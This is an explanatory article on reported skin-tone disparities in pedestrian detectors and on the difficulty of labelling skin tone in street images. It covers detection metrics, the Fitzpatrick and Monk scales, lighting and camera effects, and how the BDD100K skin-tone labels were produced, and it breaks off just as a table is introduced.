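# Skin tone and pedestrian detection: reported disparities and the problem of labelling skin tone in street images

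## How pedestrian detectors are scored and how skin tone is classified

A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in images from a vehicle's camera, so that the vehicle can brake or steer around them. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that standard detectors did worse on people with darker skin. A preprint by Li, Sarro and colleagues, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), also reported a gap, but the published version found almost no gap on average.

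To test a pedestrian detector for skin tone disparities, a researcher must determine two things about every person in a set of street images: whether the detector found them, and whether their skin is light or dark. Computer vision has standard rules for deciding whether a detector found someone, though they leave more to the researcher's judgment than one might expect. It has no comparable standard for classifying skin tone from a street image.

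### What counts as finding someone

A detector takes an image and returns a list of bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each box is an upright rectangle that should enclose one person. Some detectors return boxes only for pedestrians, while general object detectors also return them for other objects, such as cars and traffic lights. Many boxes have low scores and enclose nothing of interest, so the user normally discards those below a chosen confidence threshold.

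Researchers score a detector by comparing its predicted boxes with boxes that human annotators drew around the people in the same image (the "ground truth"). A predicted box almost never matches the annotated one exactly, so researchers measure how much the two overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

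$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by the two boxes together}}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0.

If a pedestrian's true box is 80 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share a strip 60 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, or 12,000 pixels. Each box covers 16,000 pixels, so together they cover 16,000 + 16,000 − 12,000 = 20,000 pixels, and the IoU is 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6. The pedestrian counts as detected if the required IoU is at least 0.5. If the required IoU is at least 0.75, the same prediction counts as two errors, a false positive (a predicted box with no matching person) and a false negative (a person with no matching box).

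A box of this size can be off by 26 pixels sideways and still pass at 0.5, but by only 11 pixels at 0.75. The 0.75 rule therefore mostly tests how accurately the detector outlines a person, while the 0.5 rule is closer to testing whether it found the person at all. Wilson and colleagues show street scenes with boxes that pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.75.

Scoring crowded images also requires a rule for matching predictions to people. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) describe a common one in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a study of how a pedestrian's pose affects detection. They drop predictions below the confidence threshold and go through the rest from most to least confident. They match each prediction to the true box it overlaps most, provided that the IoU is at least 0.5, and count it as a true positive. Any other predictions on that person are false positives, as are predictions that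 don't overlap any true box enough. Unmatched true boxes are false negatives.

### Miss rate and average precision

The simplest score to come out of this matching is the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to find:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{false negatives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

A detector that finds 180 of 200 pedestrians has a miss rate of 10%. The miss-rate gap is the miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians minus the miss rate for light-skinned pedestrians, in percentage points. A positive gap, such as +3 points for rates of 12% and 9%, means that the detector misses dark-skinned pedestrians more often. Li and colleagues subtract the other way round, so a positive number in their tables means that the detector missed light-skinned pedestrians more often.

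A miss rate can only be interpreted alongside the confidence threshold, the score below which a detector's boxes are discarded. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on images from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians. ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians with no threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75. The same change raised Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 1% to 11%. If a detector finds two groups equally often but gives one of them lower scores, their miss rates will be similar at a low threshold and differ at a high one.

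Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by summarising over all thresholds. Precision is the share of returned boxes that match a real person. As the threshold comes down, the detector finds more people but also returns more false boxes, and AP averages the precision along the way. Suppose an image contains three people and the detector returns four boxes which are, from most to least confident, a hit, a false positive, a hit and a hit. As each person turns up in the list, precision stands at 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and in its simplest form AP is the average of those, about 0.81. (Benchmarks use slightly smoothed versions of this.)

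AP still depends on an IoU threshold, so it has variants. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and AP75 requires at least 0.75. Plain "AP" often means the average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This is the convention of MS COCO, a widely used collection of labelled everyday images.

False positives make AP awkward for comparing groups of people. A box around a lamp post has no skin tone, so someone has to decide which group's score it should lower. Miss rate avoids this problem because it counts only real pedestrians, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues leave out fairness metrics that involve false positives for this reason. However, miss rate ignores false alarms, so a detector that covered the image with boxes of every size would score very well. Of the two skin-tone studies, Wilson and colleagues report AP, AP50 and AP75, while Li and colleagues report miss rates with an IoU requirement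 of 0.5, so the sizes of the gaps they found cannot be compared directly.

### Why auditors have to add skin-tone labels

Both studies take their skin-tone results from the same street images, which come from BDD100K, the Berkeley driving dataset that Yu, Xian and colleagues presented in *BDD100K* (2018). The dataset consists of 100,000 forty-second video clips that ordinary drivers recorded in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States, about as many by night as by day. Yu and colleagues took the 1280×720-pixel frame at the tenth second of each clip and had annotators draw boxes around objects in ten categories. The usual split gives 70,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 20,000 for the final test. The training images contain 86,047 people, only about 1.2 per image, because many of the clips show highways.

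Each box has a category, a position and a size. The annotators also noted whether something hides part of the object ("occluded") or the edge of the frame cuts it off ("truncated"), and they recorded the colour of traffic lights. They recorded nothing about people's age, gender or skin.

A detector learns to find people from the boxes alone, and annotation is slow and expensive, so the makers of a training set have little reason to pay for demographic labels. An audit that compares groups needs them, so auditors end up adding their own. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had to add child, adult, male and female labels to an older collection of pedestrian photographs before he could compare 24 detectors. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), working on face detection in *WIDER-FAIR*, still describe missing labels as a key obstacle to fairness research,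 and they too labelled an existing dataset by hand.

An annotator labels skin tone by judging it from the crop, the part of the image inside one bounding box. The 80×200 box in the example above would fill less than 2% of a BDD100K frame, and most of it would probably be clothing.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Wilson and colleagues sorted pedestrians by Fitzpatrick skin type, using types 1–3 as "light" and types 4–6 as "dark", and Li and colleagues reused their labels. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale in 1975 to choose a safe first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients who had taken a drug that sensitises the skin. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, note that he designed it for "persons with white skin" and based it on a questionnaire about sun exposure, without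 regard to skin colour. He created it partly because doctors had been going by hair and eye colour, which proved a poor guide to how skin reacts, and some patients had received the wrong dose.

The original four types ran from I (always burns, never tans) to IV (rarely burns, tans easily). Types V and VI were added in 1988 for people with brown and black skin. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* points out that types I–IV are based on reaction to sunlight, and types V and VI on pigmentation or ethnic origin. The usual split into 1–3 and 4–6 puts type IV, which began as a category of white patients, in the darker group.

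The main objection to using the Fitzpatrick scale to describe appearance is that how easily skin burns or tans is different from its colour. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* with 345 volunteers, 181 of them Black and 164 White. Each volunteer chose a Fitzpatrick type from descriptions of burning and tanning, and the researchers measured the lightness of the volunteer's facial skin with a colorimeter. The rank correlation between type and lightness (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement in order) was 0.51, falling to 0.23 within each racial group. Whether a volunteer identified as Black or White correlated more strongly with lightness, at 0.68. Howard and colleagues conclude that the scale should not be used to evaluate computer vision.

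Vasudevan and colleagues also criticise studies that assign Fitzpatrick types from photographs, as the pedestrian studies do. A Fitzpatrick type is determined by questioning people or examining them in person, so they argue that the label an annotator gives a photograph is not a Fitzpatrick type. They add that the six types have no established colour palette, which leaves annotators with little to guide them.

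It is less clear how far this damages the pedestrian results. The annotators only had to choose between two broad ranges, and did so by eye, so their labels amount to "light" and "dark" under a medical name. The objection seems stronger against the name and the position of the dividing line than against the idea that such labels track appearance to some degree. The name came from a 2018 study of software that guesses gender from faces, which was the first to use Fitzpatrick types as a stand-in for lighter and darker skin when evaluating an algorithm.

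The Monk Skin Tone scale, by contrast, describes how skin looks. It was invented by Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination by skin colour. Harvard's Department of Sociology, in *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (2026), dates the scale to 2019, and Google released it publicly in 2022 for developing and evaluating technology. It has ten reference tones with fixed colour values. In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, Monk says he chose them using fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, face-generating software, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone. In person, the user holds a printed card against the skin and finds the closest match.

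In BusinessWorld's *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias*, Monk grants that the Fitzpatrick scale separates lighter skins well, but says that most people in the world have darker skin. Monk's ten tones cover more of the range and are still few enough for annotators to manage. Courtney Heldreth of Google, Monk and others surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than either the Monk scale or a 40-shade cosmetics palette, with no meaningful difference between the latter two. This is evidence that people can find themselves on the Monk scale, but not that a stranger can place them on it from a photograph. Annotators working with face images often disagree by a tone.

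Newer datasets have moved towards the Monk scale. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing vision models across groups of people, uses it instead of the Fitzpatrick scale. Three annotators could each pick several tones for one person, which gives a spread of tones rather than a single class. The BDD100K labels were made before the Monk scale's public release.

### Skin tone, race and who does the measuring

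None of these scales measures race. Monk stresses that skin tone varies widely within every census category, and Vasudevan and colleagues report only a moderate correlation between ethnic or geographic categories and the amount of melanin in the outer skin. A detector that misses people with dark skin may therefore detect one person and miss another of the same race.

Race and skin tone are correlated enough that poor measurements of skin tone can make an analysis wrongly attribute its effects to race. Howard and colleagues showed this with simulated face-recognition scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender, but not on race. They used a statistical procedure to select the factors that explained the scores. With colorimeter readings of lightness, the procedure wrongly included race in 16.5% of runs. With lightness values from photographs taken with various cameras on various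 days, it included race in 99.6% of runs and usually dropped lightness.

Skin-tone values also depend on their source. Perceived tone is an observer's judgement of a person or picture, and it can shift with the lighting and the observer's assumptions. Vasudevan and colleagues cite evidence that physicians put non-white patients into types IV to VI largely because of their ethnicity. Self-reported tone is a person's own answer, which depends on whether the question is about sunburn or colour.

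Instruments avoid both kinds of judgement. The colorimeter in the study by Howard and colleagues lights a patch of skin a few millimetres across with its own lamps and records the colour that comes back. From such a reading one can calculate the individual typology angle, or ITA, for which Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

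where L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45 degrees, and skin with L* = 35 and the same b* has an ITA of −45. Matias and colleagues object that the formula ignores the red-green component of colour. Software can also compute ITA from the pixels of an ordinary photograph, but then the number depends on the light and the camera as well as the skin.

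Monk argues for collecting both subjective and objective measures of skin tone, since they may reflect different causes of a disparity. This isn't possible with dashcam footage. Nobody interviewed the pedestrians in BDD100K or measured their skin tone with an instrument, so every skin-tone label in the two studies was perceived from a cropped image.

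## How light, camera and distance change the skin colour in an image

The annotators who labelled BDD100K could judge skin tone only from the colours each camera had recorded. Those colours depend on a person's skin, but also on where the person stood, which way they faced, their distance from the camera and the camera's automatic adjustments. Some of these factors can change a pixel's colour more than the difference between light and dark skin does.

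### From skin to pixel

The light leaving a patch of skin equals the light falling on it (the illumination) multiplied by the share the skin reflects (its reflectance). Only the reflectance is a property of the skin. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)*, measured reflectance alone by holding instruments with their own lamps against the skin of 2,113 people, which kept out all other light. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, compared eight ethnic groups in that archive. Mean lightness (L*) was 61.2 in the Caucasian group and 39.6 in the African group, with wide variation within each.

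L* measures how light a surface looks, which is not proportional to how much light it reflects. The two mean L* values correspond to reflectances of about 29% and 11%, so the lighter skin reflects about 2.7 times as much light.

Outdoor light varies widely with shade and the direction a person faces. Marié, Moger and Brasselet (2026), in *Improving filter recommendations*, put light sensors on the glasses of 28 people in Paris on summer afternoons. The median reading was 47,700 lux when people faced the sun, 10,700 with their backs to it and 370 in the shade of trees. Turning round therefore changes the light on a face by a factor of about 4.5. Tree shade can be brighter than it was in Paris. *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions* reports more than 1,000 lux under a big tree in most sunny-day measurements, but 1,000 lux is still only about a tenth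 of the Paris median with the sun behind the wearer.

Even before the camera affects the image, darker skin facing the sun can be brighter than lighter skin facing away from it. A face that reflects 11% of the light and faces the sun sends back 47,700 × 0.11, or about 5,200 units of light. A face that reflects 29% and faces away sends back 10,700 × 0.29, or about 3,100.

The camera's exposure then depends on the shutter time, lens opening and signal amplification. A dashcam normally adjusts these automatically to suit the whole frame, so a large bright sky reduces the exposure and darkens every face below it. A dark wall behind the same people increases the exposure and lightens their faces.

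The camera then applies white balance, multiplying the red, green and blue signals by separate factors so that white objects look white under the light it has estimated. It usually applies one set of factors to the whole frame, even though shaded areas get most of their light from the sky, which is bluer than direct sunlight. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* (Morimoto, Sato and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a white pedestrian crossing whose shaded stripes consist of dark blue pixels. Skin in shade shifts towards blue in the same way. The shift is weaker at the soft edge of a shadow, where some sunlight gets in, according to *Shadow Detection in Still Road Images Using Chrominance Properties of Shadows*.

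The camera also bends the brightness scale with a tone curve, which gives dark areas more of the available values. Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, give the constants of the curve in sRGB, the usual standard for image files. Except in very dark areas, it is

$$\text{stored value} = 255 \times \left(1.055\,u^{1/2.4} - 0.055\right)$$

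where *u* is the amount of light on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the exposure is such that a perfectly white surface would just reach 1. Leaving colour aside, skin that reflects 29% ends up with a stored value of about 147, and skin that reflects 11% with about 93. If the light on the lighter skin then drops to 38% of what it was, its stored value is also 93. Many cameras add contrast of their own on top of the standard curve.

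The camera also compresses the picture, and common video formats store colour more coarsely than brightness, often with one colour value for each block of two by two pixels. Blur from the lens or from movement mixes the colour of skin with the colour of whatever is next to it.

Together, these steps cause large colour errors even for flat test patches. *Spectral Optimization of Programmable LED Illumination for Smartphone-Based Colorimetric Biosensor Readout* reports average colour errors ranging from 11.7 to 42.3 for the same 24 coloured patches photographed with a smartphone under 20 lighting set-ups. A difference of about 1 on this scale is just noticeable.

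### Lighter skin in shade or darker skin in sun

A pixel holds the product of light and reflectance, and nobody can recover two unknown numbers from their product. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, write this as

$$I = A \times S$$

where *I* is the image, *A* the albedo (the skin's own colour, free of lighting) and *S* the shading. If *S* is multiplied by any factor and *A* is divided by the same factor, the image stays exactly as it was. A mid-brown pixel is as consistent with lighter skin in shade as with darker skin in sun. This matters for an audit because the shade that makes light skin look dark may also make the person harder to detect.

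Anyone who judges skin tone from the colour of a pixel is making an assumption about the light. Feng and colleagues rendered 206 head scans of known colour into 721 images with varied lighting, and tested six programs that estimate the colour of a face from a photograph. On the darkest of six skin groups, five of the programs missed the true ITA by 47 to 84 degrees. The sixth did well on that group but missed by 95 degrees on the lightest. Feng and colleagues trace much of the error to the most widely used statistical model of face colour, which was built from data on 200 White people. Programs that rely on such a model tend to treat a dark face as light skin in dim light. *True to Tone?* (2026) describes the same error in methods that sample colours directly from a face, because they treat pixel values as reflectances. Human annotators face the same ambiguity, though their errors may not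 lean the same way.

The rest of the picture can help show whether a face looks dark because of its skin or because of the lighting. If the road, the sky and other people all look brightly lit, a dark face among them probably has dark skin. Feng and colleagues used this idea in a program called TRUST, which estimates the overall light from the full scene and uses it to estimate each face's skin colour. In training, they also penalised it for assigning different lighting to faces in the same picture.

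The full version mainly improved fairness. Its average error was 14.2 degrees of ITA, only slightly below the 14.7 of a version that used only face crops. But the spread of errors between the six skin groups, measured as a standard deviation, fell from 6.6 to 2.6. A version that estimated the light from the scene but lacked the other two features had a larger spread, 11.1.

TRUST also depends on conditions that street scenes often don't meet. Its rule about shared lighting fails when only some faces are in shadow, and Feng and colleagues note that the rule can't determine the overall level if everyone in the picture has similar skin. Context doesn't help either when a face is outside the sensor's range and is recorded as pure white or pure black, because the information about its colour is lost.

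People are good at correcting for the colour of the light when they can see the whole scene. Morimoto and colleagues lit a tabletop scene with a bright "sun" projector and a "sky" projector less than a tenth as bright, and asked observers to adjust a patch until it looked white. On an index where 0 means no correction for the colour of the light and 1 means perfect correction, observers averaged 1.16 in the scene with a cast shadow, a slight overcorrection. However, the experiment had only three observers, all of whom also wrote the paper, and they viewed a real scene for as long as they wanted. An annotator working from a cropped image has to guess the light from some clothing and perhaps a strip of pavement.

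### What halving the light does to ITA

The ITA formula, arctan((L* − 50)/b*) in degrees, can be used to calculate the effect of lighting. The usual ITA classes are very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°). According to *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, the original classes came from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry, and the darkest classes were added later.

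Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an ITA of arctan(15/18), or about 40°, which is intermediate. L* and b* both depend on cube roots of the amount of light, and the cube root of one half is 0.794. Halving the light therefore lowers L* to (65 + 16) × 0.794 − 16, or 48.3, and b* to 18 × 0.794, or 14.3. The same skin then has an ITA of arctan(−1.7/14.3), or about −7°, which is brown.

| Light on the same skin | L* | b* | ITA | Class |
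|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 86.1 | 22.7 | 58° | Very light |
| Original | 65.0 | 18.0 | 40° | Intermediate |
| Half | 48.3 | 14.3 | −7° | Brown |
| Quarter | 35.0 | 11.3 | −53° | Dark |

By the same arithmetic, a difference in lighting can reverse which of two people measures as lighter-skinned. Lu and colleagues' mean values give an ITA of about 37° for the Caucasian group and −36° for the African group. Halving the light on the first group and doubling it on the second changes these figures to −22° and 13°. This fourfold difference in light is slightly less than Marié and colleagues measured between facing the sun and facing away.

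*Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2026) argues that lighting disturbs ITA most for dark skin. The formula doesn't quite support this. ITA changes fastest when L* is near 50, so it changes a lot for light skin when the light drops and for dark skin when the light increases. Only 15 of the paper's 920 images show Fitzpatrick types V and VI, so its evidence on dark skin is limited.

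ITA doesn't include the red-green axis, a*, so two people can have the same ITA while one has a reddish complexion and the other a yellowish one. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) therefore propose using lightness together with hue, which they calculate as arctan(b*/a*). Hue has the advantage of staying the same when the light is halved, because a* and b* shrink by the same factor. But it is a poor guide to whether skin is light or dark. Calculated from the means in Lu and colleagues' data, hue is about 53° for the Caucasian group and 55° for the African group. Cabanas and colleagues still need lightness to separate their light, medium and dark groups, and lightness changes with illumination.

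### Photographs compared with instrument readings

The best test of these effects is to compare photographs of people with instrument readings of their skin. Howard and colleagues did this for the 345 volunteers described earlier. They collected photographs from many cameras, taken on the day of the colorimeter reading and in previous years, all at one facility under ordinary office lighting. The lightness of the same person's face varied between photographs by an average of 38 units of L* among Black volunteers and 39 among White volunteers. The average difference between the two groups was 13 units.

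In these mixed photographs, the correlation between image lightness and colorimeter readings was only 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.78 for same-day photographs after the researchers adjusted for each camera's average lightness. It reached 0.92 with a single webcam, a trained operator and a correction based on a plain grey background. Since the room lighting was constant, much of the original spread probably came from the cameras.

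Howard and colleagues also checked how well a single lightness threshold separated Black from White volunteers. This is a test of race rather than skin tone, but it resembles the two-way split in the pedestrian studies. The threshold misclassified about 10% of people using colorimeter readings and 32% using the mixed photographs.

BDD100K images have no grey backgrounds and their lighting varies widely, so average pixel values from its crops would probably be an even less accurate measure of skin tone. The annotators judged skin tone by eye rather than by averaging pixels, so they could also use hair, facial features and surroundings. These cues may have improved their guesses about skin tone or led them to guess race instead.

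To isolate the effect of exposure, Burrow and colleagues photographed the fingers of four volunteers with an iPhone 11 at a fixed distance, with the room lights and flash off, and changed only the exposure setting. For a volunteer with fair skin, ITA went from negative to positive as the exposure increased. One setting gave values close to the colorimeter's for all four people, so a phone can measure skin tone reasonably well if someone controls the light and knows the right setting. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* compared several careful methods on 52 people and found that the methods' results correlated, but their ITA values still differed enough to change the classification.

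Alipour and colleagues studied 920 patches of healthy skin cut from photographs of skin lesions, which were less controlled pictures. One patch from a person with Fitzpatrick type I, the palest, had an ITA of −6.6° in shadow, while one from a person with type V had an ITA of 59.3° in bright light. ITA classes matched the dermatologists' Fitzpatrick types only 22.9% of the time. Labelling every patch type II would have been right 51.3% of the time. The low match rate overstates the effect of lighting, because Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun and wouldn't match ITA perfectly under any light.

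Matias and colleagues write that a person with Monk tone 10, the darkest, may look like tone 3 in intense light, but they don't report a measurement of this. Going by the scale's published colour values, tone 3 is roughly 45 times as bright as tone 10, so a shift that large would take severe overexposure or glare off shiny skin. A shift of one or two tones would take much less of either.

### Distance, movement and darkness

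Wilson and colleagues limited their labels to people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. A box of that size around a standing person measures about 64 × 156 pixels. The head is about an eighth of a person's height, so it is about 20 pixels tall and perhaps 14 wide. It covers around 220 pixels, or 2% of the box, and part of that is hair. In a box of 3,000 pixels, about 35 × 85, the head is 11 pixels tall and covers about 70 pixels.

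A person 1.7 metres tall would be about 12 metres away in the larger box and 22 metres away in the smaller one, if the camera spreads a 60-degree view across 1,280 pixels. The pixels on the outline of the head, which mix it with the background, make up nearly 40% of the smaller head and under a quarter of the larger one. If the video format stores one colour value per block of four pixels, the smaller head has about 17 colour values.

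Movement also blurs the image. At night a camera might keep its shutter open for a thirtieth of a second. A person crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 5 centimetres in that time, or about 4 pixels at the nearer distance, which is close to a third of the width of the head. A turning car causes more blur. If it rotates by 15 degrees per second, the whole scene shifts sideways by about 11 pixels during the exposure, which is more than the width of the smaller head.

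Many pedestrians show little skin. A hat brim shades the face, a hood or scarf covers most of it, and a person walking away may show only the back of the neck and the hands. Hands can also be a poor guide to skin tone, because palms are often much lighter than the rest of the skin. Burrow and colleagues used a colorimeter to measure one volunteer's finger and found an ITA of −53° (dark) on the back and 14° (tan) on the palm side.

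At night, street lamps and headlights replace the sun. Older sodium lamps give mostly yellow-orange light, and white balance cannot restore colours missing from that light. The amount of light a pedestrian receives from headlights depends on distance. If the beam spread evenly, a person at 12 metres would receive more than three times as much light as a person at 22 metres, again a larger ratio than the 2.7 between the two average skins. Low beams also point downwards, so they light a pedestrian's legs better than their face. The camera compensates for the darkness by amplifying the signal, which amplifies the noise as well. Noise makes up a larger share of a face's recorded colour when the face reflects less light.

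## How the BDD100K skin-tone labels were made

Wilson and colleagues originally meant to label every pedestrian in BDD100K. They cropped every box marked "person" and asked annotators to choose one of four answers: light skin (Fitzpatrick types 1–3), dark skin (types 4–6), a person whose skin colour cannot be determined, or not a person. They offered the third answer because poor light, a small crop or an object in the way can make skin tone impossible to judge, and the fourth because a few of the boxes contain no person.

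### The pilot and the 10,000-pixel cutoff

Wilson and colleagues first labelled a small random sample themselves. Even a single annotator gave substantially inconsistent answers when shown the same crop on separate occasions. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, also disagreed a great deal with each other and with the researchers.

Two people may disagree because they draw the line between light and dark in different places, and clearer instructions might fix that. One person changing their own answer is more worrying, because it suggests that the crop contains too little information to decide.

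Wilson and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to how small many crops were, so they kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, which removed nearly everyone. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues counted 109,777 people, including cyclists and other riders, in BDD100K's training and validation images. Only 6,269 (5.7%) had boxes larger than 10,000 pixels. Under the earlier assumptions for a standing adult, these people were within about 12 metres of the camera.

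Wilson and colleagues say the size cutoff made hand labelling drastically easier. They give no agreement figures from before or after the cutoff, so how much it helped is unknown. The cutoff also does not address differences in lighting.

### Votes, counts and exclusions

The cutoff left 4,979 pedestrians in the training images. Wilson and colleagues showed each one to three Mechanical Turk workers and accepted any answer that at least two of them gave. A pedestrian got no label if one worker answered light, one dark and one "cannot be determined".

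They labelled the large pedestrians in the validation images themselves, and could not label the test images because BDD100K's makers had not released the boxes for those. The paper gives these counts:

| | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled | Three crowd workers per crop | The researchers |
| Large pedestrians | 4,979 | 487 |
| Light | 2,724 | 387 |
| Dark | 789 | 100 |
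| Neither | 1,466 | 0 |

In the training images, 29% of the large pedestrians therefore had no usable label. Some of these crops had a majority for "cannot be determined", some for "not a person", and others had no majority. The "cannot be determined" crops are the most likely to matter for an audit, because darkness or an obstacle that hides a person's skin may also hide the person from a detector.

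Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern left these pedestrians out of the comparison between groups but kept them in the training. The code they put online gives each of the four categories its own training weight, which sets how much the detector's errors on that category count. In their example, the weight is 5 for dark-skinned pedestrians and 1 for each of the other three categories.

How much does a two-of-three vote improve the labels? Suppose each worker has to choose between light and dark and is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

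$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

so voting halves the error rate, from 20% to about 10%. But the errors are probably not independent, because all three workers see the same crop. If shade makes a light-skinned person look dark, it is likely to mislead all of them. Voting works well against careless clicks and much less well against misleading pictures.

A unanimous vote and a two-to-one vote count equally in the final labels. Wilson and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their findings hold for the pedestrians on whom all three workers agreed.

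### The missing validation pedestrians

The validation labels matter most, because the main results of the 2019 study come from the validation images. Wilson and colleagues describe no voting rule for these labels. They write that there were only 487 large pedestrians in the validation images and list every one as light or dark. It would be surprising if every one could be labelled, because the crowd workers reached no light or dark label for 29% of the training crops, which came from the same kind of footage.

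It seems more likely that 487 is the number left after the researchers set aside the unclear crops. BDD100K has seven times as many training images as validation images. At that ratio, the 4,979 large pedestrians in the training set would correspond to about 711 in the validation set, and the 3,513 training pedestrians with a usable label to about 502, which is much closer to 487.

The night-time figures point the same way. Wilson and colleagues mention 144 large night-time pedestrians in the validation images, 15 of them dark-skinned. Yet their table of results by time of day lists 69 light-skinned and 15 dark-skinned pedestrians at night, which makes 84. The other 60 are in neither group. (The same table lists 372 pedestrians by day. That leaves 31 of the 487, who probably appear in images from dawn or dusk.)

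A separate count by Fernández Llorca and colleagues is also consistent with this, though it is weaker evidence. They counted 6,269 large boxes, 803 more than the 5,466 that Wilson and colleagues report for the two sets together. Riders account for some of the difference. If cyclists are as common among the large boxes as among the BDD100K people whom Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled (about 6.5%), they would explain roughly half of it.

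If the researchers set those 60 people aside, 42% of the large night-time pedestrians have no skin-tone label. Otherwise, 144 is a mistake, but that wouldn't explain why the validation images contain so few large pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues released their annotation files, so counting the validation boxes in them could probably settle the question.

### What the quality check can detect

Wilson and colleagues worried that cultural biases might skew the labels, and their one check was to compare the crowd workers' labels with their own. Among pedestrians with a usable label, the crowd workers marked 22% of the training set as dark, and the researchers marked 20.5% of the validation set. They took the similarity as a sign that the two methods might behave alike, but acknowledged that it could not rule out a bias common to both.

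This check compares totals for two separate sets of pedestrians, one labelled by the workers and one by the researchers, so it can't show whether the two groups would agree about any individual. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in a total. Suppose the validation set really contains 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people, and the researchers mislabelled 20 from each group. The counts would still be 387 and 100, but a fifth of the people labelled dark-skinned would have light skin.

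Labels assigned without regard to the pictures could also pass this check. If the workers had labelled a random 22% of crops "dark" and the researchers a random 20.5%, the two dark shares would match just as closely. The two labels for any given pedestrian would also agree about 66% of the time, because most labels are "light".

The check is also a fairly loose test of totals. With only 487 people in the smaller set, sampling error alone means that the underlying rates could differ by anything from about −2 to +6 percentage points. The check can still rule out a large one-sided difference, such as the workers using "dark" half as readily as the researchers.

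Other projects have since used skin-tone labels for these images, and the origin of the labels can become unclear. *InsightBoard* (2026), which presents a tool for spotting fairness problems while a model trains, describes BDD100K as containing demographic annotations, although Yu and colleagues recorded none. Its pilot data includes 2,883 people labelled light, 847 labelled dark and 6,614 labelled unknown, so almost two-thirds have no known skin tone. The light and dark counts are close to Wilson and colleagues' totals of 3,111 and 889, so the labels may well come from theirs.

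### The Joint Research Centre's labels

Fernández Llorca and colleagues made a second, much larger set of labels at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with the University of Alcalá in Spain. Five annotators labelled over 90,000 people in six driving datasets, including about 10,000 in BDD100K. They recorded each person's age, sex, skin tone and means of transport, and whether the person was in a group.

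Fernández Llorca and colleagues used the same light and dark skin-tone groups as Wilson and colleagues, plus "unknown". They considered finer categories unnecessary and too hard to label accurately. They told annotators to look for exposed skin, such as ankles, hands or neck, and to choose the on-screen button closest to it in colour. This gives annotators a definite colour to compare against, but it also makes the label depend on the colour in the image, and so on the lighting.

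These annotators had more context for judging the light than those of 2019 because their screen showed the whole street scene with a box around each person. They could also zoom in.

The size cutoff was lower, at 6,000 pixels. Fernández Llorca and colleagues wanted 90,000 people and found only 69,561 with boxes over 10,000 pixels in all six datasets, so they relaxed it. A preliminary study had satisfied them that 6,000 pixels was enough when visibility was adequate. A standing adult in a box of that size is about 120 pixels tall, with a head of about 15 pixels. (They give the minimum as about 173 × 346 pixels, but a box of those dimensions would cover nearly 60,000.)

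Before the main work, the five annotators and a coordinator labelled 15 images from each dataset together in one session. Each annotator wrote their answers on paper, and then the group compared and discussed them. Their answers converged as they talked. Sessions like this make labels more consistent, but they can also lead annotators to agree on the same mistake.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues also anticipated that annotators might notice themselves relying on a stereotype. Annotators who did could choose "unknown" or label the person anyway, so some of the labels may reflect assumptions about a person's ethnicity rather than visible skin.

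The results differ widely between datasets. In the table below, "dark among labelled" is the dark share excluding unknowns. "Disagreement" comes from a subset of people whom all five annotators labelled.

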